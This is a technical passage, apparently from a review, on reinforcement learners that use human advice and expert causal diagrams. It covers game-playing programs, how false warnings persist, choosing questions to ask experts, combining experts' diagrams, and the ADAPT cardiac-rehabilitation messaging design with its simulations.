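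Without advice, the median person finished nine of the ten games, and the program finished all ten within 10 lives. Human advice reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the program. The researchers also measured the area under each learning curve on a scale from 0 to 1, which rewards finishing more levels with fewer lives. Advice raised this score by the following amounts:

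| Learner | Advice from a person | Advice from the program |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Program | 0.04 | 0.088 |

People learned about equally well from both sources (0.12 and 0.15, not a statistically significant difference). The program learned more from program-written messages than from human ones, because it can only use statements about rules, and human players wrote things like "orange is like terminator" or advised patience. The players' lack of knowledge was not the problem, since when the program wrote advice based on games that people had played, other copies of the program learned more from it than from what those people had written.

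Warnings worked especially well. In four games, players who had read a warning about a danger died 37% to 67% less often. In a game that requires combining objects to make new ones, players who had read about combining objects found the essential combinations 43% to 83% faster. Advice helped least in games that depend on quick reactions, such as shooting at moving targets, because a player who knows the rules still has to practice. Human messages also helped the program little in two games where people described complicated rules imprecisely or left out important ones.

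Removing the language model's proposals lowered the program's score by 0.058. The reduced program still scored about 0.03 higher than it did without advice, so scoring theories by the message helps even when the message doesn't guide the search.

The researchers compared their program with two learners that had no explicit theory of the game. A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, completed no level within 10 lives. With 2,000 episodes per game it could solve four of the games, but it completed no level in three others. Llama 3.1 70B, playing on its own with a notepad for its conclusions, never completed more than one level of any game, and human advice didn't significantly help it. A program that knew the true rules from the start solved most games in its first life, so a learner mainly needed to know the rules.

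The result for Llama is weak evidence about current language models. In *Twin* (2026), a much stronger model played a different set of games with hidden rules, without advice from people. It scored 7.8% when it played directly, 61.1% with standard software for writing and running code, and 93.3% when it also wrote the rules of each game as a program and checked them against every move it had seen. Even a strong language model therefore did much better with an explicit theory that it could test.

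In another experiment, Colas and colleagues gave each copy of the program only two lives before it had to write a message for the next copy, and repeated this for ten generations. In the eight games that the first generation had not mastered, later generations scored 0.44 to 0.57 higher than the first. Progress was uneven in two games. One of them has two workable strategies, and a message that described only one strategy could steer the next player away from the other.

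### A false warning that protects itself

Suppose a player starts with even odds on whether yellow kills, and then reads "avoid yellow". If that message is 12 times as likely when yellow kills as when it is harmless, the odds that yellow kills rise to 12 to 1, or 92%. The player touches yellow anyway and survives. This doesn't prove yellow is harmless, because it might kill only under certain conditions, but suppose survival is 10 times as likely if yellow is harmless. The odds then fall to 1.2 to 1, or 55%. A second harmless touch lowers them to 0.12 to 1, or 11%, which is below the 50% the player started with before reading the warning.

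But a player that believes the warning won't touch yellow. However long it plays, its record will contain no touches, whether yellow is deadly or harmless. That record is equally likely either way, so the odds stay at 12 to 1. Curiosity doesn't lead the program that Colas and colleagues built to test the warning either. If the warning leads all 20 candidates to predict that yellow kills, the exploration value of touching it is zero, and the program loses 100 points for every simulated touch that ends the game.

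Something like this happened in the study, where about 11% of the human messages contained errors. One message warned that green blocks were dangerous in a game where they were harmless. In the first three episodes, the person who read it and the program both avoided green blocks completely, while other players touched them five times on average. A single false warning can't show how often this happens or how long it lasts, but the calculation above explains why the mistake can persist.

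By contrast, a player who reads a false statement that yellow is safe will soon touch it and find out, possibly losing a life. False warnings therefore tend to outlast false reassurances. Psychologists call a similar pattern the *hot stove effect*, in which people who have one bad experience avoid anything like it and never learn that it was unusual. According to *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024), the bias arises even if a bad impression only makes people try something less often. Testing yellow occasionally would therefore reduce the bias but not remove it.

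The player could also allow for mistaken speakers. The factor of 12 assumes that whoever wrote the message knew the rules. If 10% of writers have the facts about yellow backward, the factor becomes

(0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12) ≈ 5.2

This factor can never exceed 0.9/0.1 = 9, however strongly the warning is worded. The player will then need less of an incentive to touch yellow. The player can also learn how reliable the writer is from claims that are safe to check. If the writer claims that gray squares never move, and they do, the player has reason to doubt the warning about yellow without risking a life.

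Experiments with simulated advisers support this approach. In *Learning to Trust* (2025), learners that ignored the reliability of their adviser did much worse when the advice was poor, and the learners that did best had the adviser's true reliability built in. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated an expert who chose the best of 20 actions half the time and otherwise chose at random. In one of the two problems tested, a learner that assumed the expert was always right kept losing reward, while one that estimated the expert's reliability switched to its own data.

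### Asking about one arrow at a time

Colas and colleagues used whatever message a player wrote. An expert who can answer questions can be more useful, if the learner asks about the right things. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) presents a method for choosing which questions to ask an expert about a causal diagram. The "preferences" in the title are the expert's judgments about what causes what, not preferences among outcomes.

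The method starts from data that someone has already recorded, and uses it to generate several hundred or more candidate diagrams. For a pair of variables i and j, the expert can answer that i directly affects j, that j directly affects i, or that neither does. The method allows for wrong answers. Using σ, the function from the Bradley-Terry model that turns any number into a probability, it assumes that

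P(expert reports an arrow) = σ(β₁ a)

P(expert says i → j, if she reports an arrow) = σ(β₂ d)

The number a measures the strength of the effect between the two variables in a candidate diagram, and d measures how much stronger it is from i to j than from j to i. An expert is thus more likely to miss weak effects than strong ones. The values β₁ and β₂ represent how reliable she is. After each answer, the program multiplies the weight of every candidate diagram by the probability of that answer under that diagram, so an answer about one arrow changes the odds of entire diagrams.

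To choose the next question, the program calculates how much information it can expect from the answer:

expected information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each candidate's prediction)

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that RAEL used to decide when to ask for advice. Suppose that half the candidate diagrams on the ward have an arrow from parcel weight to slipping, and that the expert answers such questions correctly 90% of the time. On average, the candidates predict a yes with probability 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each candidate on its own predicts one answer with probability 90%, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the question is worth the difference, 0.53 bits. If the candidates were just as divided about the battery, but the expert could only guess, both entropies would be 1 bit and the question would be worth nothing. A program that asked about whatever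 it was most uncertain about would rate the two questions equally.

Bonilla and colleagues tested the method on measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, for which biologists have a reference diagram with 17 arrows. The table gives the average number of arrows that the program would have had to add, remove or reverse to match the reference. This number was about 28.8 before any questions.

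| How the program chose questions | After 5 | After 20 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information | 25.6 | 17.8 | 15.1 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 25.7 | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| At random | 25.8 | 21.5 | 17.3 |

The program made about as much progress with 20 well-chosen questions as with 40 random ones. The absolute results are less impressive. Eleven variables form only 55 pairs, so 40 questions could cover most of them, and a diagram with no arrows would be only 17 changes away from the reference. The final diagrams were more informative than an empty one because they contained many correct arrows, but they also contained many false ones.

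In a larger test with 50 human genes, the method did best from about 100 questions onward. With fewer questions, a fixed list that the program drew up at the start did about as well. Asking about whatever was most uncertain gave worse results as the number of questions grew.

All the experts in these tests were simulations that drew their answers from the reference diagrams. The method still worked when the simulated expert reversed 15% of the arrows it reported, or answered "no arrow" for 20% of them. The researchers also prove that the program will settle on the true diagram, as far as the data and the answers can identify it, if the correct answer is always the most likely one and the program asks about every doubtful pair repeatedly. This requires an expert whose errors vary from one answer to the next. A real expert who is wrong about an arrow's direction will probably give the same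 wrong answer each time, and the program would grow more confident in the mistake, as with the nurse's repeated labels in policy shaping.

How much an expert helps also depends on how often she is right. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) combines several programs that infer causal diagrams from data and asks an expert about the arrows on which their diagrams differ. On a score that balances missing arrows against false ones, its method scored higher than a comparable method without an expert only once the expert was right about half the time, roughly the level of guessing. Even with a less accurate expert, a larger share of its arrows was correct, probably because it adds, without consulting her, any arrow that most of the programs infer. But it missed more of the true arrows than the other method unless the expert was right more than about 80% of the time.

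These programs don't act on the diagrams they find. But a ward robot could start from such a set of weighted diagrams and sample one for each episode, as the partial-diagram algorithm of Mutti and colleagues does. The robot needs fewer trials when fewer arrows remain in doubt.

### When experts disagree

A learner can use Bayes' rule to combine statements from several experts by multiplying their likelihood ratios, provided the experts made the statements independently. If two players independently write "avoid yellow", and each message is 12 times as likely if yellow kills, the odds that yellow kills go from even to 144 to 1. If one of them writes "yellow is safe" instead, and that message is 12 times as likely if yellow is harmless, the two messages cancel out. But if the second player copied the warning from the first, the odds should stay at 12 to 1. The learner therefore has to know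 where its experts got their information, which their messages seldom include.

Combining whole causal diagrams is harder. A majority vote on each arrow may seem fair, but it can produce a diagram that makes no sense. Suppose three experts propose these diagrams:

- A → B → C
- B → C → A
- C → A → B

Two of the three experts' diagrams include A → B, two include B → C, and two include C → A. The majority diagram is therefore a loop in which every variable causes itself, although no expert proposed one. Bradley, Dietrich and List proved in 2014 that no method of combining causal diagrams can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, including that it accepts any set of diagrams, never produces a loop and doesn't let one expert decide everything.

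Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, get around this result by merging only compatible diagrams. Roughly, two experts are compatible if, for every variable they both describe, one gives a more detailed version of what the other says, and the merged diagram uses that version. For example, one expert on domestic violence says that violence makes a victim more likely to call the police, which makes an arrest more likely. Another says that violence leads to arrest, and that arrest affects later violence through formal and informal penalties. The first expert gives more detail about what leads to an arrest and the second about what follows it, so the merged diagram runs from violence to the call, the arrest, the penalties and then later violence.

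If experts contradict each other, the method doesn't force a compromise. It keeps several diagrams and gives each a probability. Alrajeh and colleagues describe three experts on famine. Expert 1 says that political conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields. Expert 2 says that conflict causes famine directly. Expert 3 agrees with expert 2 and adds that government corruption causes conflict. A policymaker's confidence in them is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Expert 1 can't be right if either of the others is, which leaves four possibilities:

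| Who is right | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only expert 1 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 14% |
| Only expert 2 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |
| Only expert 3 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 21% |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |

Each weight is the probability that the named experts are right and the others wrong. Dividing each weight by their total, 0.56, gives the last column. Confidence in expert 1 falls from 40% to 14% because two others contradict her. As with the warnings about yellow, this drop is justified only if experts 2 and 3 reached their views independently.

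The policymaker may not need to settle the dispute. Conflict contributes to famine in all four cases, directly or through crop yields, so reducing conflict is reasonable whoever is right. Reducing corruption has an effect only if expert 3's diagram is correct, and the probability of that is 54%.

Some disagreements arise because each expert has left out what she doesn't study. If a plumber lists leaks as the cause of wet floors and a cleaner lists mopping, both can be right. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2020) extended the definition of compatibility to cover such cases.

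Experts can also agree on the diagram and differ only about the probabilities. Averaging their probabilities can add a dependence that every expert has ruled out. Suppose two experts agree that wet floors and low batteries are independent, but one thinks that each occurs 90% of the time and the other thinks 10%. They put the chance of both at once at 81% and 1%, which averages to 41%. But if the two were independent and each had the average probability of 50%, the chance of both would be 25%. A robot that used the averages would conclude that wet floors and low batteries tend to occur together, and would need more trials than if it knew they were unrelated. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) proves that a *logarithmic opinion pool* avoids this problem. It multiplies the experts' probabilities, each raised to a power that reflects the expert's weight, and rescales the results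 to add up to 1.

A single weight per expert is often too crude. In *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people about causes and effects among eight variables related to lung disease. Their confidence varied widely, and they disagreed far more on some questions than on others. Lin and colleagues contrast a lung specialist, who is reliable about smoking and symptoms but knows nothing about the risks of travel, with a general practitioner who has an opinion on everything and is sometimes wrong. Building one diagram per expert and then combining the diagrams loses information about which parts each expert was sure of. The paper describes an alternative that models every answer separately, based on how hard the question is and how much that person knows about it. This makes better use of partial knowledge but takes more computation.

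Consulting more experts helps only if they make different errors. If most of them share a misconception, combining their answers will make the learner more certain of it. Lin and colleagues suggest asking a language model for a second opinion in such cases, but a language model is trained on what people have written and may well share the misconception. If the learner can test the claim safely, its own trials are a more independent check.

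## A health study designed around an expert's causal diagram

A learner can try an action thousands of times in a game or simulation, but it gets only a few hundred attempts per patient when it sends messages to heart patients, who may stop using the app if the messages annoy them. In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) used an expert's causal diagram to design a learner for this situation. Their system, ADAPT, decides twice a day whether to send a cardiac rehabilitation patient a suggestion to be physically active.

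### Twelve decisions for each reward

The planned study will follow 150 patients for about 36 weeks each. ADAPT will choose the messages for about 75 of them. These patients will wear a Fitbit activity tracker and use HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages physical activity. The learner will make one decision each morning and one each afternoon from Monday to Saturday, or 432 decisions per patient.

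Liu and colleagues reward the learner for how the patient feels about being active, rather than for step count. Messages can make people walk more for a while without creating a lasting habit, and people who feel good about exercise are more likely to keep it up. A weekly survey measures this feeling with 12 questions, and the average answer, from 1 to 7, is the patient's *affect score*. Each score covers twelve decisions. The learner keeps a separate policy for each patient and updates it only with that patient's data, so each policy has about 36 rewards to learn from.

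Many of these rewards will be missing. In an earlier ADAPT study, the 28 patients whose data the researchers used for their simulation skipped 90 of 308 weekly surveys, or 29%. Ten patients completed all 11 of their surveys, and two completed only one. In the new study, about half the surveys will be shorter, with three questions. If patients respond at the same rate as before, the learner will receive the full affect score in only about 13 of the 36 weeks.

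### Choosing what the learner needs to remember

The tracker, the app and the surveys produce far more variables than a learner can use with so few rewards. The diagram helps to narrow them down. In simplified form, it has two pathways from a message to the affect score:

- Benefit: message → more steps and more expected enjoyment → affect score at the end of the week
- Burden: message → less use of the app → lower perceived usefulness next week → fewer steps and less expected enjoyment → affect score one week later

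"Expected enjoyment" is the patient's answer to a daily question about how the next activity will feel. "Perceived usefulness" is how useful the patient finds the app.

In this diagram, what happened in one week affects later weeks only through the affect score and perceived usefulness. Once the learner has estimates of these two variables, it can discard most of the details of earlier weeks. What remains is a state of 15 numbers:

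| Part of the state | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Weekly estimates | Affect score, uncertainty about that score, perceived usefulness |
| This week so far | Steps after each decision, expected enjoyment, app page views, tracker wear, daily surveys completed |
| Present circumstances | Steps in the past two hours, steps yesterday, recent messages, share of messages the patient responded to, share of active days, weekday or weekend, morning or afternoon |

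The Q-value is a weighted sum of features built from these numbers, with 27 weights. The terms for 16 of the weights are the same whether or not the app sends a message, so the choice depends on the other 11.

Gao, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times*, had worked out the theory for choosing such a state. They studied an earlier plan for HeartSteps, with five decisions a day and one daily reward, the patient's commitment to being active. They require the state to be a *sufficient* summary of history. This means that the learner can compute it from what it has already observed, and that

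P(future rewards | state, action, history) = P(future rewards | state, action)

The rest of the patient's history would then not help predict rewards. Gao and colleagues proved that no other state in their framework allows a better policy. A state that omits information does worse if that information would change the best action. Learning should be easier with a smaller sufficient state than with a larger one.

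In Gao and colleagues' diagram, messages affect the reward only through the steps the patient takes in the next 30 minutes and the patient's immediate reaction to the app. If the learner has records of both, it can leave the day's earlier messages out of its state. But HeartSteps had not recorded the immediate reactions, so Gao and colleagues had to put the earlier messages back in. The right state therefore depends on what the system measures as well as on the diagram.

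### The HeartSteps simulations

Gao and colleagues tested their learner on simulated versions of 42 real HeartSteps users. Each simulation covered 252 days, and they repeated it 100 times. They compared their learner with four alternatives:

- a learner that chose all five of the day's messages in the morning, from 32 possible combinations
- a learner that treated each day as a separate episode and ignored effects on the next day
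- a learner that tried only to increase steps in the next 30 minutes
- a program that sent messages at random

They built seven versions of the simulation, and their learner earned the highest average reward in six. The exception was a version with stronger benefits, where almost constant messaging was close to the best policy and the learners that ignored delayed effects did about as well. In every version, a state without step counts led to lower rewards than the sufficient state.

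Three of the seven versions contradicted the diagram. In one, the previous day's commitment affected how much people used the app. In another, messages affected commitment directly. In the third, the previous day's commitment and app use affected how much people walked before a decision. Gao and colleagues' learner still did best. It uses the diagram to choose its state but learns its Q-values from data, so it can account for an effect missing from the diagram if the relevant variables are in the state.

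However, the sufficient state was the same in all three cases, so the errors in the diagram had not caused the learner to leave out anything it needed. An arrow from a variable outside the state would be a harder test. For example, if poor sleep made messages counterproductive and the diagram omitted sleep, the learner could not adapt its messages to how well someone had slept.

### Estimating the weekly states

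ADAPT has to estimate the affect score whenever a patient skips the full survey. It uses a particle filter, the method that the video game program used to track its candidate theories. Here each particle is a possible history of the patient's weekly scores. The filter predicts the new score from the previous score and from the past week's steps and expected enjoyment. If the patient completes the full survey, the answer replaces the prediction. If the patient completes the short survey, the filter combines that result with the prediction. For example, if the prediction is 4.4, the short survey indicates 5.0, and both are equally reliable, the estimate is 4.7.

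The diagram allows the filter to use the week's steps as evidence about the scores at both the start and the end of the week. A patient who starts the week feeling good about exercise tends to walk more, and walking more tends to improve the score at the end of the week. The average of the particles becomes the reward, and their spread becomes part of the state so that the learner can take the uncertainty into account when making decisions.

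For perceived usefulness, the evidence is too weak to fit a separate model to each patient. The researchers instead used the earlier study to fit a single formula, which stays fixed:

usefulness = 0.92 + 0.12 × last week's estimate + 0.32 × page views + 0.23 × tracker wear + 0.91 × daily surveys completed

The weekly survey also asks patients how helpful and pleasant they find the app, but the fitted formula gives these answers a weight of zero. Liu and colleagues explain that the patients' daily behavior contains the same information. Still, the learner estimates how useful patients find the app without using their ratings.

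The design also assumes that a skipped weekly survey indicates low perceived usefulness and gives no further information about how the patient feels about exercise. This may be wrong. If patients skip the survey in weeks when they have come to dislike exercise, the estimates of how much they like it in those weeks will be too high, and the learner will overestimate how much its messages help.

### Dividing the reward among messages

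A message that annoys a patient can lower perceived usefulness within a week, but its effect on the affect score takes another week to appear. Liu and colleagues use potential-based shaping to give the learner an earlier signal:

reward = new affect score + γ × new usefulness − old usefulness

The discount factor γ is 0.9 per week. If perceived usefulness stays at 2, the added terms come to 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. If it falls from 2 to 1.5, they come to 0.9 × 1.5 − 2 = −0.65, so the drop lowers the learner's immediate reward by 0.45 points. In theory, adding these terms leaves the best policy unchanged.

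Shaping still produces only one number per week. Liu and colleagues add *reward redistribution* to find out which of the 12 decisions contributed to that number. It works in three steps.

1. The program estimates what each message changed. Expected enjoyment, for instance, comes from one survey a day, so a model divides it between the previous day's morning and afternoon decisions. For steps, the program counts only the part it attributes to the message. Otherwise a patient who always walks in the morning would make morning messages look effective.
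2. A second model uses these estimates, along with the state at each decision, to predict the weekly reward as a sum of 12 parts:

   r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₂ ≈ weekly reward

3. Each part becomes the reward for its own decision.

Suppose the weekly reward is 5.4. The model might assign 0.4 to every decision, for a total of 4.8, and an extra 0.2 to each of three morning messages that led to long walks. The learner can now learn from each of those three messages, rather than only from the weekly total.

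Redistribution would also leave the best policy unchanged if the 12 parts always added up exactly to the weekly reward, but the model fits the rewards only approximately, so this guarantee doesn't hold. If the model credits the wrong pathway, the learner could end up choosing messages that increase steps without improving how the patient feels.

### Starting from earlier patients

The earlier study was a *micro-randomized trial*, in which the app randomized each patient twice a day to receive a suggestion or not. According to FindATrial's *ADAPT*, a copy of the study's registry entry, the participants were completing or had recently completed cardiac rehabilitation at Michigan Medicine, and each took part for three months.

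Liu and colleagues use these records to set a prior for each of the 27 weights in the Q-function. Fitting all the earlier patients together gives the prior mean. Fitting each patient separately shows how much a weight varies from person to person, which gives the prior variance. Suppose the average weight for an afternoon message was 0.3, and a new patient's own data suggest −0.1, with a variance of 0.04. If earlier patients were much alike, with a variance of 0.01, the combined estimate is

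(0.3/0.01 − 0.1/0.04) / (1/0.01 + 1/0.04) = 0.22

If they differed widely, with a variance of 0.25, the same calculation would give −0.04. The learner therefore relies on earlier patients where people tend to respond alike, and adapts sooner to the individual where they don't.

To keep exploring, the learner uses *randomized value functions*. It keeps many versions of the Q-function, each deviating randomly from the best estimate, and the deviations shrink as evidence accumulates. The probability of sending a message is the share of versions in which sending it has the highest value, much as policy shaping counts how often each action comes out highest.

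Liu and colleagues also keep this probability between 10% and 90%. Even if every version predicts that afternoon messages do harm, the app will send one in about 10% of cases. This way, a mistaken belief can't persist for lack of trials, as the false warning about yellow squares could. The limits also give the researchers randomized data to analyze after the study. However, some patients will receive messages that the learner predicts will be unhelpful.

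### What happened in simulation

By July 26, 2026, 43 patients had completed the earlier study. Liu and colleagues excluded eight who had provided too little data and seven whose affect scores were already so high that they had little room to improve. They fitted a set of statistical models to each of the remaining 28. They then simulated 200 studies, each with 75 patients drawn from these 28, so most of the 28 appeared several times in each study.

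To measure how much messages can achieve, the researchers compared a nearly ideal policy with never sending any, and divided the gain by the ordinary variation in a patient's total score. This effect size was about 0.5 in the models as fitted. They also made a version with a stronger burden, where it was nearly 0.3, and one with a stronger benefit, where it was about 0.8.

| Learner | Total affect score over 36 weeks |
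|---|---|
| Standard version | About the same as sending at random |
| Standard version with γ = 0.5 | Lower than with γ = 0.9 |
| With a separate value function for the weekly states | No better than the standard version, and slightly worse with small effects |
| With shaping | About the same as sending at random |
| With shaping and redistribution | Slightly better than random with small and medium effects, clearly better with large ones |

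With γ = 0.5, an outcome three weeks later than another counts only an eighth as much, so the learner undervalues lasting effects. The separate value function was meant to carry information between weeks more directly, but it added weights that the learner had to estimate from the same few rewards.

The standard version did no better than random sending because it learned very little. Its average probability of sending a message stayed close to 50% in both the morning and the afternoon. With redistribution, at medium and large effect sizes, the averages moved to about 53% in the morning and 47% in the afternoon. The change was larger for some patients, including one simulated patient who responded mainly to morning messages and whose morning probability reached about 71% by the end of the study. These changes are modest for nine months of learning, even with the advantages of a diagram and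 a small state.

The simulated task may be harder than the real one in one respect. Liu and colleagues set the prior means of the Q-function's weights to zero and multiplied their variances by ten, so the simulated learners did not begin with the earlier patients' average responses. They plan to use informative priors in the real study, but the simulation doesn't measure how much this would help.

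### How much the diagram contributed

Every learner in the simulation used the diagram to choose its state and to estimate the affect score and perceived usefulness. No learner used all the recorded variables or a state chosen without a diagram, so the results can't show whether the diagram saves trials overall. Among the ways of using the diagram to assign credit, redistribution along its pathways helped, while shaping alone and the separate weekly value function did not. The researchers tested redistribution only together with shaping, so it is unclear whether redistribution would be enough by itself.

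A learner without the diagram would not necessarily do worse. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, reducing a neural network's inputs to the smallest sufficient set usually lowered its rewards. ADAPT has far less data and uses a simple weighted sum, so a small state is more likely to help, but someone would have to test this.

The models of the simulated patients also contain the diagram's pathways, and for some effects Liu and colleagues built in a mild expectation about the direction, for example that a recent run of messages reduces steps. If the experts have overlooked an arrow, it is probably missing from the simulated patients too, so ignoring it would not worsen any learner's performance. The version with large effects also favored redistribution, because the researchers created it by strengthening the pathway from messages through steps to the affect score, and redistribution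 uses steps to assign credit.

To check that the simulation was realistic, Liu and colleagues compared it with the patients' real records. For the main variables, between 90% and 98% of the real measurements fell within the range that contained 95% of the simulated ones. But the researchers had fitted the models to the same patients and the same 12 weeks, so the comparison can't show whether the simulation is accurate for weeks 13 to 36, when patients may tire of the app.

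### From simulation to real patients

Health apps already use reinforcement learning with real people. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe four rounds of HeartSteps. The first was with sedentary adults, the next two with adults who had high blood pressure, and the last with adults who had obesity. But in January 2026 they knew of no deployed system that learned online and explicitly used a causal diagram to learn faster. Their survey is not a systematic review, but they are well placed to know because it comes from the same Harvard group as the HeartSteps and ADAPT papers. They call for researchers to state and justify the assumptions in their diagrams, test how much the results depend on those assumptions, and develop methods that measurably reduce the number of trials.

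ADAPT could be the first exception to the survey's statement that no such system exists, if the new study has started on schedule. Liu and colleagues planned to begin it in fall 2026, but their paper still describes it as forthcoming, so it doesn't establish that any patients have started. The earlier study took longer than planned. It was due to enroll 60 patients and finish by March 31, 2026, yet only 43 had completed it almost four months later, according to BiotechHunter's *ADAPT Micro-Randomized Trial*, another copy of the registry entry.

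The researchers will assign half the patients to ADAPT and half to conditions without it, so they can find out whether the system as a whole improves how patients feel about exercise. To find out whether the diagram makes learning faster, they would also need a group of patients whose learner worked without the diagram.

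## When the expert is wrong or leaves something out

In the HeartSteps simulations, a wrong causal diagram did little harm, because the learner's state still contained every variable it needed. Other mistakes do more damage. On the hospital ward, an expert's advice could fail the robot in four ways, and each calls for a different remedy:

- *A false claim.* The expert says that the fast route is dangerous on a wet floor, and it isn't. The robot can only find out from a trial that could contradict her.
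- *A missing fact.* She sends the robot through a side door and forgets to mention that the door needs a badge. Everything she said is true, but the robot gets stuck.
- *A true claim applied too widely.* The fast route really is dangerous on her ward's old linoleum, but the robot follows the same rule on a ward with non-slip flooring.
- *Sound advice that limits later improvement.* The quiet route is best for a robot that takes corners too fast. A robot that slowed down at corners could use the fast route safely, but if it always obeys, it never gets to practice.

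### A locked door and a flat battery

*Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) is mainly about guidance that leaves out facts. In its example, a household robot has to reach a spot behind a locked door. There are several keys, but only the red one fits, and the battery will run out unless the robot recharges on the way. The person instructing the robot may not know that the keys differ, or may not think of the battery.

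The instructions take the form of a *planning model*, a list of actions with their preconditions and effects. *Preconditions* are facts that must be true before the robot can take the action, and *effects* are facts that the action makes true or false. In one version of the test, the expert knew about the charging dock but not about the different keys:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
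| Pick up a key | none | has a key |
| Recharge | has a key | charged |
| Open the door | has a key | door open |
| Go through the door | door open, charged | in the far room, door ajar |
| Go to the destination | in the far room | at the destination |

This model wrongly assumes that any key opens the door and that the door stays ajar after the robot has gone through. In fact, the door closes by itself. Some earlier methods, which trained a separate policy for each action and then carried out the plan, would fail at "go through the door" because the robot can never be in the far room with the door still ajar.

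Guan and colleagues extract only the model's *landmarks*, the facts that every plan in the model must make true to reach the goal, and the order in which they must become true. Here the robot must have a key before it can recharge or open the door, do both before it reaches the far room, and reach the far room before the destination. The method ignores side effects that no later action needs, so it leaves out "door ajar". The robot needs a way to check whether each landmark is true in its current state, but nobody has to tell it how to carry out the actions.

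Guan and colleagues also define when an imperfect model is still useful. The facts that describe the goal must be true only in states where the robot has succeeded. At least one successful path must also make the facts true in an order that agrees with one of the model's plans. That path can include steps the model leaves out, such as a detour to the charging dock, and all the model's other plans can be wrong. Since the landmarks belong to every plan, their order also holds on the successful path.

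The condition allows for omissions but not for false claims about order. If the expert said the robot must open the door before picking up a key, no successful path would fit her model, and its landmarks would misdirect the robot. Nobody can check the condition from the model alone, because it depends on how the real task works.

### Several ways to reach each landmark

A robot that only wants to make "has a key" true will pick up the nearest key, which is the wrong one. To avoid this, the program learns several policies for each landmark, called *skills*, and rewards them for ending in different states. If skill z ends in a state s where the landmark is true, it earns

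1 + α log P(z | s)

A skill z that reaches the landmark in state s earns 1 + α ln P(z | s), where P(z | s) is the probability that a robot found in state s got there by skill z, and α is small enough to keep the total above zero. A skill that misses the landmark earns nothing. Suppose α is 0.5 and two skills fetch the nearest key equally often. Each earns 1 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.65. If one of them switches to the red key, both earn 1. Similarly, one skill for "door open" can earn more by arriving with a charged battery, even if nobody has mentioned the battery.

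A second learner uses Q-learning to find which sequence of skills reaches the goal. Three skills for each of five landmarks give 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences, which is few enough to try.

Guan and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments and ran every learner with ten random seeds. Besides the household, they used a Minecraft task in which the learner builds a ladder, and a Mario game in which it must fetch two keys from a lower floor. In the Mario game, the ladder breaks after one use and a tube leads only downward, so the learner has to go down by the tube and return by the ladder. One of the methods they compared used the same landmarks but learned only one skill for each:

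| Task | What the expert's model got wrong | What the learner with one skill per landmark did |
|---|---|---|
| Household, version 1 | Any key fits | Took the nearest key |
| Household, version 2 | Nothing about the lock, the keys or the battery | Opened the door without recharging |
| Minecraft | One piece of wood is enough | Brought one piece to the workshop |
| Mario | No tube, no hidden key, a ladder that never breaks | Went down by the ladder and ignored the hidden key |

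A learner that followed the expert's plans action by action also failed. In the household it could never complete "go through the door", and in the other two environments it made much the same mistakes as the learner in the table. Two other learners, which had no skills, failed because the tasks were too long for them. One received potential-based shaping for each landmark it reached, and the other received a reward only at the goal. The method with several skills per landmark solved every task with a high success rate. It also succeeded about 90% of the time in a version of the Mario game where the learner saw only images.

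When the researchers supplied complete and correct models instead, the plan follower and the learner with one skill per landmark succeeded every time, so the gaps in the expert's model had caused their failures. However, the missing fact always left a visible difference in the state, such as the color of the key or the number of pieces of wood. If a robot could not sense its own battery level, it could not distinguish arriving with a charged battery from arriving with an uncharged one, and the bonus for variety would not help. The bonus also rewards differences that don't matter, so a robot on a ward could learn ten ways of reaching a bed that differ only in the position of a curtain. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that learning varied skills can become intractable when a large state space has many trivial features.

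### Choosing among several versions of a rule

Variety helps a robot find what the expert forgot to mention, but it doesn't help if the robot obeys a rule that forbids the best action. In *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Theocharous and colleagues (2022) therefore start from several candidate rules instead of one. One of their examples is a program that recommends movies. Earlier research had found that users like varied recommendations, but not whether a program should offer three genres or four, or whether it should count the last five movies or the last ten. A true general claim can become a bad rule when someone makes it precise, so the researchers wrote 12 versions of the rule for their test.

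Each version is a *constraint*, which lists the actions that the program may take in each state. The algorithm creates one learner per constraint, and usually one more with no restrictions. It then repeats three steps:

1. It chooses the learner with the highest value of

   average return + c √( ln t / n )

   where t is the number of episodes so far, n is the number in which this learner was in charge, and c is a constant, set to 1 in the tests.
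2. The chosen learner acts for one episode. The other learners also train on the record, as far as the actions in it satisfy their own constraints.
3. The algorithm may eliminate the learner it has just used. It does so if the learner's value estimates have stopped changing much, another learner has a higher average return, and a less restricted learner is still available.

The second term in the formula makes the choice *optimistic* because it adds more to the scores of learners with fewer episodes. Suppose that after 100 episodes one learner has averaged 0.6 over 90 episodes and another 0.5 over 10. The first scores 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83 and the second 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the algorithm tries the second again. The last condition for elimination protects against mistakes, because every policy the eliminated learner could have followed is still available to the less restricted one.

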